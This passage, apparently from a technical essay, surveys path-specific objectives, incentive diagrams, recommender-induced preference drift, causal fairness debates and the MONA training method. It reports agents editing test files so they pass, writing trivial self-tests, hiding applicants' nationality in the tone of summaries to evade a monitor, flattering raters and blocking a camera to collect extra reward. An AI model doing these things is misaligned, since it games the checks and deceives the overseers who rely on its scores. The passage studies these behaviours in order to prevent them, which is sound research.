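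Armstrong thought this understated the danger. In his view, an agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable, which is worse than an occasional accident. The reply was that there might indeed be subtleties here, and the exchange didn't resolve them.

An experiment by Krueger and colleagues gives Armstrong's worry some support, although it concerns a different mechanism. In a small game, an agent cooperates or defects at each step. Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by half a point and raises its reward at the next step by one point. An agent trained only on immediate reward should therefore defect, but in three of five runs, a Q-learning agent trained this way kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

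This happens because the agent usually repeats its last action, so when it cooperates, it usually also receives the point for having cooperated before. Repeated cooperation yields 0 per step and repeated defection yields −½, so cooperating appears to give more reward. The agent therefore behaves as if it valued future reward, although its objective gives it no reason to.

Carey describes a related ambiguity in the diagrams. We can model a Q-learner as an agent that maximises reward, in which case it may have a control incentive on the next state. We can also treat only the component that picks the highest-valued action as the agent, which makes its effect on the next state a side effect. The machine is the same in both cases, and its influence may be just as finely tuned to the reward. A diagram with no control incentive is therefore not very reassuring if an equally good diagram of the same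 system has one.

### Impact incentives

Carey's thesis introduces the impact incentive to cover predictable side effects as well as deliberate control. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable W, relative to a baseline policy π′, if every optimal policy π satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(W^{\pi},W^{\pi'})\big]>c$$

Here $W^\pi$ is the value of W under π, δ measures the distance between two values, and c is a positive threshold. The definition depends on whether acting optimally changes W, regardless of whether the change helps the agent.

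The baseline is a robot that waits, and δ is the difference in points per parcel. The path-specific robot's best policy is to sort fast, which lowers the rate by 1. It therefore has an impact incentive on the rate for any threshold below 1, though it has no control incentive. The standard robot's best policy is to sort carefully, which leaves the rate at its baseline value, so it has no impact incentive. It does have a control incentive, because its four parcels would earn only 4 points at the lower rate.

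Carey writes that any variable with a control incentive also has an impact incentive. The standard robot shows that this depends on the baseline. If the baseline were a robot that sorts fast, the standard robot would have both incentives.

The graphical criterion is easy to meet. A diagram admits an impact incentive on W if and only if both W and some reward variable are downstream of the decision. A control incentive requires a path that runs through W to the reward, whereas here two separate paths are enough:

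A → W

A → R

If W is not downstream of the decision, no policy changes it. If no reward is downstream of the decision, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so an optimal policy need not change W. When both W and a reward R are downstream, we can build a model in which the action is either 0 or 1 and both W and R equal the action. The optimal action is then 1, which gives W a different value than a baseline that always chooses 0.

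A path-specific robot can still affect the scoring console in the real environment, so a diagram of that environment admits an impact incentive. The same applies to *MONA*. Its agents have no control incentive on later states, but their actions still affect those states and earn an immediate reward, which is all that Carey's criterion requires. The designer could rule out an impact incentive from the diagram alone only by making it impossible for the agent to affect W.

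Adding a penalty for changes to W limits the impact, but it also makes the reward depend on W, so the agent gains a control incentive to keep W near the baseline. Carey considers this appropriate when the designer knows how W should behave, for example if a recommender is meant to protect its users from political extremism that other people are promoting.

### A simulated news service

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on a content-recommendation simulation that Krueger and colleagues built. A small neural network takes each user's type as input and selects a type of article. Users who get good recommendations return more often, and users become more interested in the topics the system shows them. A recommender can therefore improve its accuracy by predicting users better or by making them more predictable.

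Each recommender learns step by step from its current predictions, which gives it no incentive to change users. But the simulation also includes population-based training, in which many recommenders run in parallel and copies of the best ones periodically replace the worst. A recommender that has made its users more predictable scores well and gets copied, so the selection step can favour changing users.

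Krueger and colleagues found that selection made recommenders accurate sooner and made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. At lower accuracies, selection produced less change than ordinary training.

Farquhar and colleagues' version had 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 environments. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, with selection every 10 steps, and they repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the service as robust. For the path-specific variants, they computed the selection score with stand-in values for the interests, using each of the three baselines in turn.

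| Recommender | Drift in users' interests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selection | more than with any path-specific variant by the end | similar to the path-specific variants |
| Path-specific selection, three variants | reduced by similar amounts, with the policy baseline marginally best | no meaningful loss |
| Context swapping | small at first, larger later | slower to improve, then better |
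| Random recommendations | some drift | no learning |

Loyalty changed at about the same rate under all the methods. This is what the designers wanted, because they had left the path through loyalty open.

The random recommender had learned nothing and had no incentive to change anyone, but it still caused drift, because users in this simulation always grow more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift because it repeatedly shows people their favourite topics, whereas random recommendations spread the effect over all ten topics. Removing the control incentive therefore does not remove the part of the drift that comes from doing the task well.

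The experiment shows that the objective can weaken one cause of drift, but it doesn't measure how unstable real users' preferences are, because the programmers built the drift into the simulation. The drift curves also don't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In the ice-cream example, Farquhar and colleagues could compare the agents using a corrected reward. They don't do so here, saying that they don't know what would be desirable for users' preferences. The simulator also gave them direct access to every user's interests, which a real designer would have to infer from clicks.

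### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues' own remedy is context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If a recommender makes its users more predictable, the benefit goes to the competitor that arrives next, so the selection step no longer favours the first recommender for doing this.

In the cooperation game, swapping reduced unwanted cooperation among agents trained with selection to nearly the level of agents trained without selection. The main exceptions were small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

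Swapping worked much less well in the news service, as Krueger and colleagues themselves reported. Farquhar and colleagues found that it slowed learning at first, which made the drift look small, so researchers running only a short experiment could have mistaken slow learning for a successful safeguard. Later, swapping made the recommenders more accurate, because each had learned from many different groups of users, and the better recommendations caused more drift.

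They also point out that a learner eventually returns to an environment it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the control incentive without removing it. Swapping is the earlier method they fault for letting its comparison environments drift from the real one.

### Evidence about users and evaluators

No later experiment seems to have trained an agent on a path-specific objective and then measured whether it shifted real users or evaluators, though recent studies examine parts of the question.

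*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers the closest comparison between motivated and unmotivated influence. In conversations about public policy, a language model acting as judge found manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3 per cent of responses when the researchers explicitly steered the tested model towards them, and still found them in 8.8 per cent without explicit steering. However, the steering was an instruction rather than a training incentive, and a cue in a response doesn't show that anyone's belief changed.

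Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) show in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* that side effects can also develop after training. A model's outputs change the world, and the changed world affects its later outputs. In such a loop, the model can cause harm while pursuing an objective, possibly one that nobody stated. A designer who checks only the training objective would miss these side effects.

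A system's later updates can also make an accidental influence last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform temporarily promoted one category of video. Users' responses to the promotion can enter the recommender's training data, and if the next update includes them, the campaign continues to affect what people see after it ends. Training on a path-specific objective has a similar weakness, because each round starts from the state the agent actually reached.

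Stability also depends on how people respond. In the mathematical model in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), opinions range from −1 to +1. A user starts at $x_0$ and the system keeps recommending content at $u_0$. If the user always clicks, the opinion approaches

$$\eta x_0+(1-\eta)u_0$$

where η measures how strongly the original opinion holds. With η = 0.4, a user who starts at −1 and sees only content at +1 ends up at 0.2. Under another way of responding to the same recommendations, the opinion returns to −1, and under a third the drift stays within a fixed limit. Knowing only what the recommender shows is therefore not enough to establish whether users' opinions are stable.

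*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) provides a useful experimental design for studying evaluators. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's choices between examples of behaviour. The researchers tried to shift those choices by showing people extra information, by training them and by rewording the question. Each experiment had a control group and two groups that the researchers pushed towards different ways of judging. To test how stable evaluators are, one could keep the control group and replace the deliberate pushes with an agent's ordinary output.

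### Testing before deployment

A designer can never see the same user both with and without the agent, so measuring each person's change runs into the identification problem described earlier. Carey points out that the designer can instead compare the *distribution* of the delicate variable under the agent with its distribution under a baseline. Randomly assigning users to the two systems is enough for this. However, the comparison can miss changes that cancel out. If a recommender turned half of its cat lovers into dog lovers and an equal number of dog lovers into cat lovers, the two distributions would be identical.

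The two limits on influence in *Constructive Alignment* could serve as the threshold for passing the test. When nobody can observe preferences directly, the paper proposes comparing what people choose in a fixed situation. For instance, a news service could offer both groups the same menu of articles and measure how far their choices differ. The designer still has to decide how large a difference to accept.

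Testing with only a random agent would be misleading. In the news service, the extra drift from selection appeared only in fairly accurate recommenders, so the test agent needs to be about as capable as the one the designer will deploy. It would also help to test both an ordinary agent and a path-specific one. The designer could compare the two to estimate how much of the change comes from the incentive, and use the change under the path-specific agent to see how much remains without it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using path-specific agents to study incentivised side effects in this way.

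Simulated users make such tests cheaper, but they aren't yet a good substitute for people. According to *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), language models' predictions of how far a conversation would shift someone's beliefs correlated with the actual shifts at only about 0.3 to 0.5, which means they accounted for roughly 9 to 25 per cent of the variation. The predictions also erred systematically in one direction or another, which averaging over more simulated users would not correct. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, conversations with synthetic participants contained more manipulative cues than those with real ones.

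An agent's effect on a scoring file is much easier to test than its effect on a person. The designer can save a copy of the file, let the agent work, compare the file with the copy, and restore it before the next run. The REALab result for the agent with a secure reward channel was a measurement of this kind.

Even a perfect test record leaves some risk. If 300 independent runs leave the file unchanged, the designer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of damage is at most about 1 per cent per run, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05. At that rate, a robot that works 10,000 shifts could damage the file about 100 times. The calculation holds only if the robot behaves in the warehouse as it did in the test, so the designer would have to repeat the test whenever further training changes its behaviour.

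## When does the choice of blocked paths become arbitrary?

Pearl's procedure returns a definite number for any causal diagram and any set of blocked arrows, but the designer still has to decide which variables to draw, how finely to divide them, and which of the resulting paths to call unintended. These decisions are rarely controversial with a scoring file and much harder when the reward comes from a person. Farquhar and colleagues call this difficulty an obstacle to using their method, because in real settings "it is unclear how to carve up reality".

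### One chatbot, two graphs

Suppose a chatbot helps people find mistakes in their household budgets, and its reward is the user's rating of each reply. The rating is the sum of K, how well the user understands the mistake afterwards, and M, how pleased the user feels. The default action is a bare answer.

| Reply | K | M | Rating | Score if the user's judgement is blocked | Score if only mood is blocked |
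|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear explanation | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Flattery | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A standard chatbot flatters, because flattery gets the highest rating. To prevent this, one designer draws a graph with a single node between the reply and the rating, J, for the user's judgement:

A → J → R

People's judgement is easy to manipulate, so the designer marks J as delicate. Every reply then scores zero, so the chatbot has no incentive to explain the mistake rather than flatter the user.

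Another designer draws knowledge and mood separately and blocks only the path through mood:

A → K → R

A → M → R

Now the explanation scores 3 and flattery scores nothing.

Both graphs describe the same environment and predict the same rating for every reply, so the total effects are the same. Only the path-specific effects differ, because the finer graph lets the designer block part of what the coarser graph represents as a single unit.

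Dividing the variables does not guarantee a better result. Suppose K records how sure the user feels about the budget, not how well they understand it. A chatbot that tells the user "you were right all along" then raises K and gets credit for flattery through the open path. The designer could split K again, into true and false beliefs, and then split those. If this went on until every possible message had its own node, choosing which nodes to block would amount to listing the forbidden messages. Part of the appeal of the path-specific objective was that the designer didn't need such a list.

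### What could make one graph the right one?

A structural causal model assumes modularity, which means that each variable's function is a separate mechanism that could be changed without altering the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, cite the philosopher James Woodward's test that mechanisms are distinct if each can, at least in principle, be changed independently of the others. The warehouse example easily meets this test because the manager can change the points per parcel without moving any parcels.

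The designer could test whether knowledge and mood are separate paths by giving some users an explanation in a neutral tone and others a compliment that contains no information. If the compliment also changed what users believed about their budgets, the graph with two separate paths would be wrong.

But if the division passes, the graph with one node is still accurate, because replies affect the user's judgement and the judgement determines the rating. Evidence can therefore rule out a false division, but it doesn't oblige the designer to use a true one. The reason to prefer the finer graph here is practical. The designer wants to encourage explanation but not flattery, and the coarser graph can't distinguish the two.

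Two nodes in a graph may sometimes describe the same change. When a nervous pupil discovers that they can solve a problem, for example, learning this and gaining confidence may be one change. A graph that gives each its own node would still produce a score for a pupil who learns this without gaining confidence, though no such pupil could exist.

### When one reply changes both

Suppose the chatbot now gives an encouraging explanation, which raises both K and M to 4 and earns a rating of 8. With mood blocked, this explanation scores 3, the same as the neutral one, so the chatbot has no reason to add the encouragement or leave it out. However, an auditor who calculated T for this reply would attribute 3 of its 6 extra points to tampering, even if the encouragement was sincere and the user deserved it.

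This gets more complicated if mood affects learning. Suppose an encouraged user takes in more of the explanation, so that K reaches 6 and the rating reaches 10. With M held at its default value, the simulated user learns only as much as they would from the neutral explanation, and the score stays at 3. The objective doesn't count the additional understanding because it came through mood.

The designer could try to allow this by leaving A → M → K → R open and blocking only the arrow from M to R. The encouraging explanation would then score 6 + 1 − 2 = 5. But M now has to take its actual value for learning and its default value for the rating, which makes it a recanting witness. Experiments can still determine the score here because the rating is a simple sum, but they can't for a general rating function. Blocking paths more selectively may therefore match the designer's intentions better but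 make the score harder to calculate.

### Honest and deceptive messages on the same path

The guessing game that Sahbane and colleagues studied is a harder case. Blocking the sender's influence on the other player left the sender with nothing to learn, but it learned the best honest policy when a shield filtered out deceptive ones. The shield worked because its definition of deception makes distinctions that the causal path alone does not capture.

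That definition comes from Ward, Everitt and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. As Sahbane and colleagues restate it, a sender deceives another player about a proposition if

- the sender intentionally causes the player's decision,
- the player has a false belief about the proposition, and
- the sender does not believe the proposition.

The definition of belief refers only to behaviour. A player believes a proposition if they act as though they had observed that it was true, and would have acted differently if they had observed that it was false.

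Suppose that in one round of the guessing game the number is 1 and a guess of 2 pays the sender more. A deceptive sender reports 2, and the other player guesses 2. All three conditions then hold. The other player acts as if the number were 2, which is false, and the sender has seen that it is 1. The sender also intends the guess, because it would be equally content to report the truth if a guess of 2 were guaranteed.

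An honest sender also intends to cause the other player's guess, since that is how it earns points, but the belief it causes is true. The path-specific objective removes this intention from honest and deceptive senders alike. This is enough to prevent deception, because the definition of deception requires all three conditions.

A finer graph would not solve this, because honest and deceptive reports both travel along the arrow from the sender's message to the player's guess. A report is deceptive when it does not match the number, and this is a relation between two variables rather than a route between them. Adding a node for whether the guess is correct wouldn't help, because honest and deceptive reports both affect it, in opposite directions. The same difficulty arose with the agent that could either ask for a correction or avoid one.

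The designer still has to choose variables when using the shield, because its program checks for deception only about the proposition it is given as input. A sender that told the truth about the number while misleading the player about something else would pass. The behavioural definition also excludes beliefs that don't affect what the player does, so a lie the player never acts on doesn't count as deception.

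### Five reasons for calling a state delicate

To help decide which variables to mark as delicate, Farquhar and colleagues list five reasons why it may be hard to specify a reward for a variable. The last column applies each reason to the chatbot.

| Reason | What it means | Does it apply to the chatbot's user? |
|---|---|---|
| Not ordered | There is no acceptable ranking of the possible values, or it would be unethical to write one down | To their judgement in general, but hardly to understanding an arithmetic mistake |
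| Vague | A ranking exists, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it | To mood, since feeling cheerful is not always good for someone who is overspending |
| Unenforceable | The agent could change the mechanism that applies the reward | Only if the chatbot can alter the rating system |
| Illegal | The law forbids rewarding the agent for this influence | Only if such a law covers the service |
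| Structural | The designer leaves the variable unrewarded because of the agent's role in a larger system | To mood, if the company uses it as a separate check on the chatbot |

Farquhar and colleagues compare the structural reason to a judge's position, since a judge may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. An engineer can check whether a reward is enforceable, and a lawyer can advise whether it is legal, but it is harder to say who could settle whether people's possible opinions have an acceptable ranking. They acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is "a complicated ethical decision".

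The list also assumes that the variables have already been chosen. A designer could use it to justify blocking either the user's whole judgement or only their mood, so it doesn't determine which of the two graphs to use.

Farquhar and colleagues made this kind of choice in their simulated news service. They left the path through loyalty open because they considered it acceptable to build loyalty by providing a good service. A user's loyalty rises whenever they click on an article, so the variable doesn't separate a satisfied reader from one who has trouble stopping. A designer worried about compulsive use would have reason to split it into separate variables.

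### The older dispute over fairness

Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms have argued for years about which paths to block. In their graphs, the cause is a protected attribute such as sex or race, and the outcome is a decision such as whom to hire. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of the attribute on the outcome along disallowed paths.

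Nabi and Shpitser give the example of hiring at a construction agency. An applicant's gender could affect the decision directly, through the number of children they have, or through a test of physical strength. Nabi and Shpitser consider the direct influence and the influence through children inappropriate, but the strength test reasonable. For an accounting job, the path through a fitness test might be discriminatory. The causal graph could have the same arrows in both cases, so the difference has to come from knowledge of the job. Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue" and treat human intuition as the gold standard for judging a method.

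But people can disagree about which paths are unfair. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35 per cent of the women. The gap vanished within departments; it arose because women more often applied to departments that rejected more people. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, say that the effect of gender through department choice is not unfair. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, agree, arguing that applicants control their choice of course and that free will overrides whatever cultural conditions led to the difference. Someone who believes that schools steered girls away from certain subjects could reject this conclusion while accepting every admission figure and every arrow in the causal graph.

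Several later papers leave the choice of which paths to block to whoever applies the method. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) refers to ethical standards and context, and *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as letting institutions decide which paths are admissible. In an example from *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), an admissions committee accepts the effect of race through college preparation but rejects its effect through test scores, which may reflect access to coaching or cultural bias in the tests. Leaving the choice to the institution is a problem because it can select the paths that clear it of unfairness.

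A decision may also be unfair even when the path is acceptable. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) considers a trial system that uses defendants' incomes. If race affects income through discriminatory hiring, the path is objectionable. But the path is acceptable if a group has low incomes because it chose to live modestly for cultural reasons, and basing a trial decision on income might still seem unfair to its members. Similarly, an agent may do something objectionable through a path that its designer intended, as the robot did when it threw parcels onto the shelf.

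### Can the paths be separated at all?

Counting the attribute's whole effect is one way to avoid the dispute over paths. Kusner and colleagues do this in their main definition, under which a decision is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. They illustrate it with a graph in which race affects whether someone defaults on a loan, then redraw the arrow to pass through employment, which depends on the person's qualifications and on whether the employer is prejudiced. The definition forbids basing the decision on the default in either graph. A path-specific definition might give different answers for the two graphs, because someone could call the route through employment legitimate once it appears.

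Total effects therefore don't depend on how finely one divides the route between cause and outcome. But they also don't separate the effect of the chatbot's explanation from the effect of its flattery, so a designer who used them to avoid choosing paths would lose the distinction that paths were introduced to make.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object more fundamentally that a graph with an arrow from sex to department choice presupposes a trait, sex by itself, that would keep its meaning if all its supposed effects changed. They argue that many of these effects are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a given society. If so, an analyst could not switch them off one at a time as if they were separate consequences. They propose instead diagrams of what constitutes a social group, which would show what a debate about discrimination has to address. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes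 that existing causal diagrams could be reformatted in this way.

Kusner and colleagues defended the causal approach by treating a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes, such as a different name on a job application. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids modularity by using "backtracking" counterfactuals. These leave the causal mechanisms intact and describe which earlier circumstances would have had to be different.

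Only part of the objection carries over to tampering. An experimenter can set an agent's action, so it is clear what changing it means. But the objection applies to mediators in a person's mind, such as the pupil's knowledge and confidence. It has little force against a scoring file, because engineers built it as a separate component and can replace it.

### Whose intentions count?

For tampering, the simplest answer is that the designer's intentions determine which paths to block, since the test is meant to detect influence through unintended paths. Requiring a written record before training could keep the designer from redrawing the graph after seeing the results. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a document, called a Causal Card, for fairness audits. It records the graph behind a claim, its main assumptions and omissions, whether the finding holds under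 alternative graphs, and how the institution should respond.

For the warehouse, a record that the robot may change the shelf but not the scoring file would settle most disputes. The chatbot's designer may have intended only good ratings, which the chatbot could get through flattery as well as explanation. A designer may also intend something harmful, such as ratings that depend on users' loneliness. In that case, the record would show that the chatbot used the intended path, but not that the path was acceptable.

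Another possibility is to let the affected person decide which paths to block. This could handle cases in which one person welcomes a path that another objects to, much as the strength test suits one job and not the other. For example, a user who asks for encouragement may welcome influence through mood, while one who only wants to know why the budget doesn't add up may not.

However, people can't easily approve or reject a path they don't notice, and flattery tends to work best when its target takes it for an honest opinion. The agent may also change people's standards. In Carroll and colleagues' example, the man who has come to believe conspiracy theories wants more of them. Asking people before the agent starts avoids that problem, but it binds them to standards they may later abandon for good reasons. It also doesn't settle cases in which several people are affected. A shop's customers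 and its manager may disagree about whether the chatbot should cheer customers up before it recommends a purchase.

The two approaches seem to work better together. The designer can document which influence the task needs, and the people affected can veto some of it. Neither can determine whether knowledge and mood are separate mechanisms, so that still has to be tested by experiment.

### Does the verdict survive a different graph?

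A designer who is unsure which graph to use can calculate the result under each candidate. Kusner and colleagues point to a method that enforces approximate fairness in several competing causal models at once. They recommend treating any causal model as provisional, because infinitely many sets of functions can fit the same observations and experiments.

The table applies this idea to the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot can also change the stored rating from 2 to 10, and both designers block the path through the database.

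| Reply or action | T, judgement blocked | T, only mood blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation | 3 | 0 |
| Flattery | 4 | 4 |
| Encouraging explanation | 6 | 3 |
| Changing the stored rating | 8 | 8 |

The results for flattery and for changing the stored rating are the same in both graphs. The verdict on the clear explanation depends entirely on which graph is used. For the encouraging explanation, both graphs show some influence along a blocked path, but the amount differs. An auditor could report the results for flattery and for changing the stored rating with more confidence than the other two.

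Real data can produce larger disagreements. Nabi and Shpitser analysed the Adult dataset, which has nearly 49,000 public records on people's work, education and income. They drew the graph by hand and disallowed gender's direct effect on income and its effect through marital status. They estimated that a woman's odds of a high income would be about three times higher if she were treated as a man along those paths. Zanna and colleagues later applied three procedures that infer causal graphs from data to one set of features from the same dataset. Paths that matter for fairness were present, absent or unresolved, depending on the procedure. The threefold difference therefore depends on a graph that other reasonable methods might not reproduce.

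Zanna and colleagues recommend accepting "undetermined" as a legitimate audit result. They also distinguish uncertainty about an unmeasured common cause or the direction of an arrow from disagreement about whether a path is legitimate. Better data may resolve the uncertainty about the graph. Comparing graphs doesn't help with the disagreement, because people who agree on the graph can still disagree about the path.

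The comparison also depends on which graphs the auditor includes. With no paths blocked, every action in the table would pass the test, including the change to the database. An auditor can make the graphs agree by leaving out those that give different results, so someone has to justify the selection.

Convenience is a poor reason for choosing which paths to block. Nabi and Shpitser criticise an earlier method that deleted paths from a graph until the remaining effect became identifiable. They call this "redefining success", because a result from a graph that the analyst believes to be false is weak evidence about fairness in the real world. They suggest measuring the missing variables or calculating bounds. Alternatively, the analyst can use the identifiable effect along a larger set of paths as an upper limit.

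That last option works only if the effects along all the included paths have the same sign. If the chatbot's designer can't separate mood from knowledge, the combined effect of the encouraging explanation is 6 points, which is a valid upper limit for the 3 points that came through mood. But a misleading compliment might raise the rating by 4 points through mood and lower it by 3 through the user's understanding. The combined effect is then 1 point, below the 4 the designer was looking for.

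Comparing graphs is less useful for training than for auditing, because a training objective has to score disputed replies that an auditor could leave undecided. To be safe under every plausible graph, a designer might block every path that should be blocked under at least one of them. For the chatbot, this means blocking the user's whole judgement, which again makes the explanation worthless.

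## Can the test be applied to language models?

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model's reply is the action, and the reward is a score from a program, another model or a person. Some language models act as agents and also run commands on a computer. Suppose one of them has to fix a bug. Its action A changes the code C, as the task requires. The same action may also change the test files F, the log L that records what the agent did, or the grader G that produces the score R. Four paths then lead from the action to the score, and the developer intends only the first:

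A → C → R

A → F → R

A → L → R

A → G → R

The prompt affects both the action and the score, but it comes before the action, so no causal path from the action to the score runs through the prompt. In a longer conversation, however, each reply becomes part of the next prompt.

Training then uses the score to update the model's weights, which shape its later actions. If the developer also trains the grader on people's ratings, a reply that misleads a rater can raise the scores of similar replies in future.

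Whether the developer can block a path depends on how much control they have over the variable on it.

| Variable | Record it? | Restore it? | Simulate it under the default action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test files | yes | yes, from a copy | yes, they usually stay as they were |
| Log of the agent's actions | yes, on a machine the agent can't reach | yes, from that machine | yes |
| Automated grader | yes | yes, by reloading its program or weights | yes, by running it again |
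| Human rater's beliefs | partly, by asking questions | no | only roughly |
| Model's weights after an update | yes | yes, from a saved version | yes, at the cost of another training run |

### Test files and human raters

Suppose the bug fix has ten tests and the agent's code passes four of them. The agent edits the other six so that they always pass, and scores 10. If the developer copies the original files back before scoring, the same code scores 4. The difference of 6 is T(a) for the path through F when the default action leaves the files alone.

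Restoring the files doesn't stop an agent from writing code that recognises the ten tests and prints the expected answers. That code passes the original tests too, and its whole effect on the score goes through C, so T(a) is zero.

Restoring the test files also lets an agent benefit from what it learns by editing them, which a strict path-specific objective would not. For example, an agent might add a line to a test that prints an intermediate value, use the output to find a bug, and fix it. With the files restored, the agent still gets full credit for the fix. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, the agent would also make its later decisions from the unedited files, so the edit would earn nothing. The looser rule seems better for a coding agent.

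Variables that involve chance are harder to handle because Pearl's procedure needs the same random terms in both runs. Developers can fix the random seeds, but *MONA* mentions that running a model across parallel devices adds further randomness. A second run under the default action may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the agent's choice.

The developer can't restore a human rater's earlier beliefs from a saved copy, so someone who has read a persuasive but false answer can't rate a different answer as if they had never read the first. Using a new rater for each turn of a conversation would stop an early reply from influencing later ratings through one person's beliefs. But each rater still has to read the reply they are rating, and that reply can mislead them. Blocking their beliefs altogether would leave them no basis for a rating, as happened with the budget chatbot.

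### Rewards that stop at the current step

The training method MONA, which Google DeepMind researchers proposed in January 2025, doesn't require the developer to separate good changes in a rater's beliefs from bad ones. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its immediate reward and all the rewards that follow. At step i, in state $s_i$, it looks for the action that maximises

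$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

where γ discounts later rewards. MONA replaces the sum with an overseer's judgement:

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, Filan (2025) describes this approval as a human's sense of whether actions are generally good. The overseer has to give approval without seeing what the action led to, so reward from later consequences never trains the earlier step.

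We can derive the first term from a path-specific objective. Suppose the designer marks everything after the current step as delicate. All later rewards then keep the values $\bar r_j$ that they would have under the default action, and the score is

$$\Big[r_i(a)+\sum_{j>i}\bar r_j\Big]-\Big[r_i(\bar a)+\sum_{j>i}\bar r_j\Big]=r_i(a)-r_i(\bar a)$$

The later rewards cancel and the last term is the same for every candidate action, so only the immediate reward remains. MONA then adds the approval to make up for the useful foresight that this blocking removes.

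MONA therefore blocks more than a typical path-specific objective. In the warehouse, a robot with a path-specific objective still gets credit today for parcels that its action will help it shelve tomorrow. A MONA robot gets that credit only if the overseer foresees the benefit. However, MONA does not require the designer to supply stand-in values or divide the state into robust and delicate parts.

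Sebastian Farquhar is the first author of both papers, but *MONA* says little about how the two methods relate. It cites the work on path-specific objectives as an analysis of the incentives for reward hacking (getting a high reward through behaviour the designer doesn't want). It says decoupled approval has a similar aim but relies on stronger assumptions. It also notes that the recommender in *Agent Incentives*, which is rewarded for predicted clicks, is a special case of MONA with the environment's own reward removed.

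### Tests, loans and a camera

The MONA paper compared its method with ordinary training in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards in each environment, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

The first environment reproduces the coding problem in a form that restoring files can't solve, because the agent has to write the tests itself. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and the dataset contained 1,149 Python problems, 649 of them for training. The agent first wrote ten tests. Another model scored them for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote code, and its score was the fraction of its own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 points per character.

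After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the agent was writing one trivial test and repeating it ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, the test used a list that was already in order, and the agent's solution returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command also saved eight characters, worth 0.016 points. Across ten runs, ordinary training produced higher scores than MONA, but the resulting code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

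The rewards for the tests had a weight of only 0.1. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn the full 0.1, and the code then passes 70 per cent of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the penalty for length, the total reward is 0.8 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests, which is 0.1 in both cases. This removes the incentive to write trivial tests, but doesn't encourage thorough ones in this example.

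The researchers also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it. They acknowledge that this affects what the model explores and learns, so the experiment is better evidence about incentives than about how often ordinary coding agents would cheat this way.

In the second environment, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant after seeing only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that income and expenses predicted the correct decision 70 per cent of the time, while nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without nationality was

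$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 and the MONA agent about 0.4. Both kept the monitor's average penalty below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary agent had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. For one Welsh applicant, it described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the same finances left very little disposable income.

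The researchers checked that nationality caused the decisions by changing it in the applications and keeping everything else the same, including which decision counted as correct. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The penalty for mentioning nationality doesn't seem to have caused the concealment, because in one experiment a sign error rewarded the agent for mentioning it, and the agent still hid the information in the tone.

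A path-specific objective would face the same difficulty here as in the guessing game, because honest and coded summaries affect the decision through the same path. MONA blocks that path too, but the summary still has its own reward, and in the second step the agent learns to make good decisions from neutral summaries.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four board on which an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point, and each step loses 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The intended reward is +1 for the first box and −1 for the second, so blocking the camera earns 2 observed points and 0 intended points, before the step penalty.

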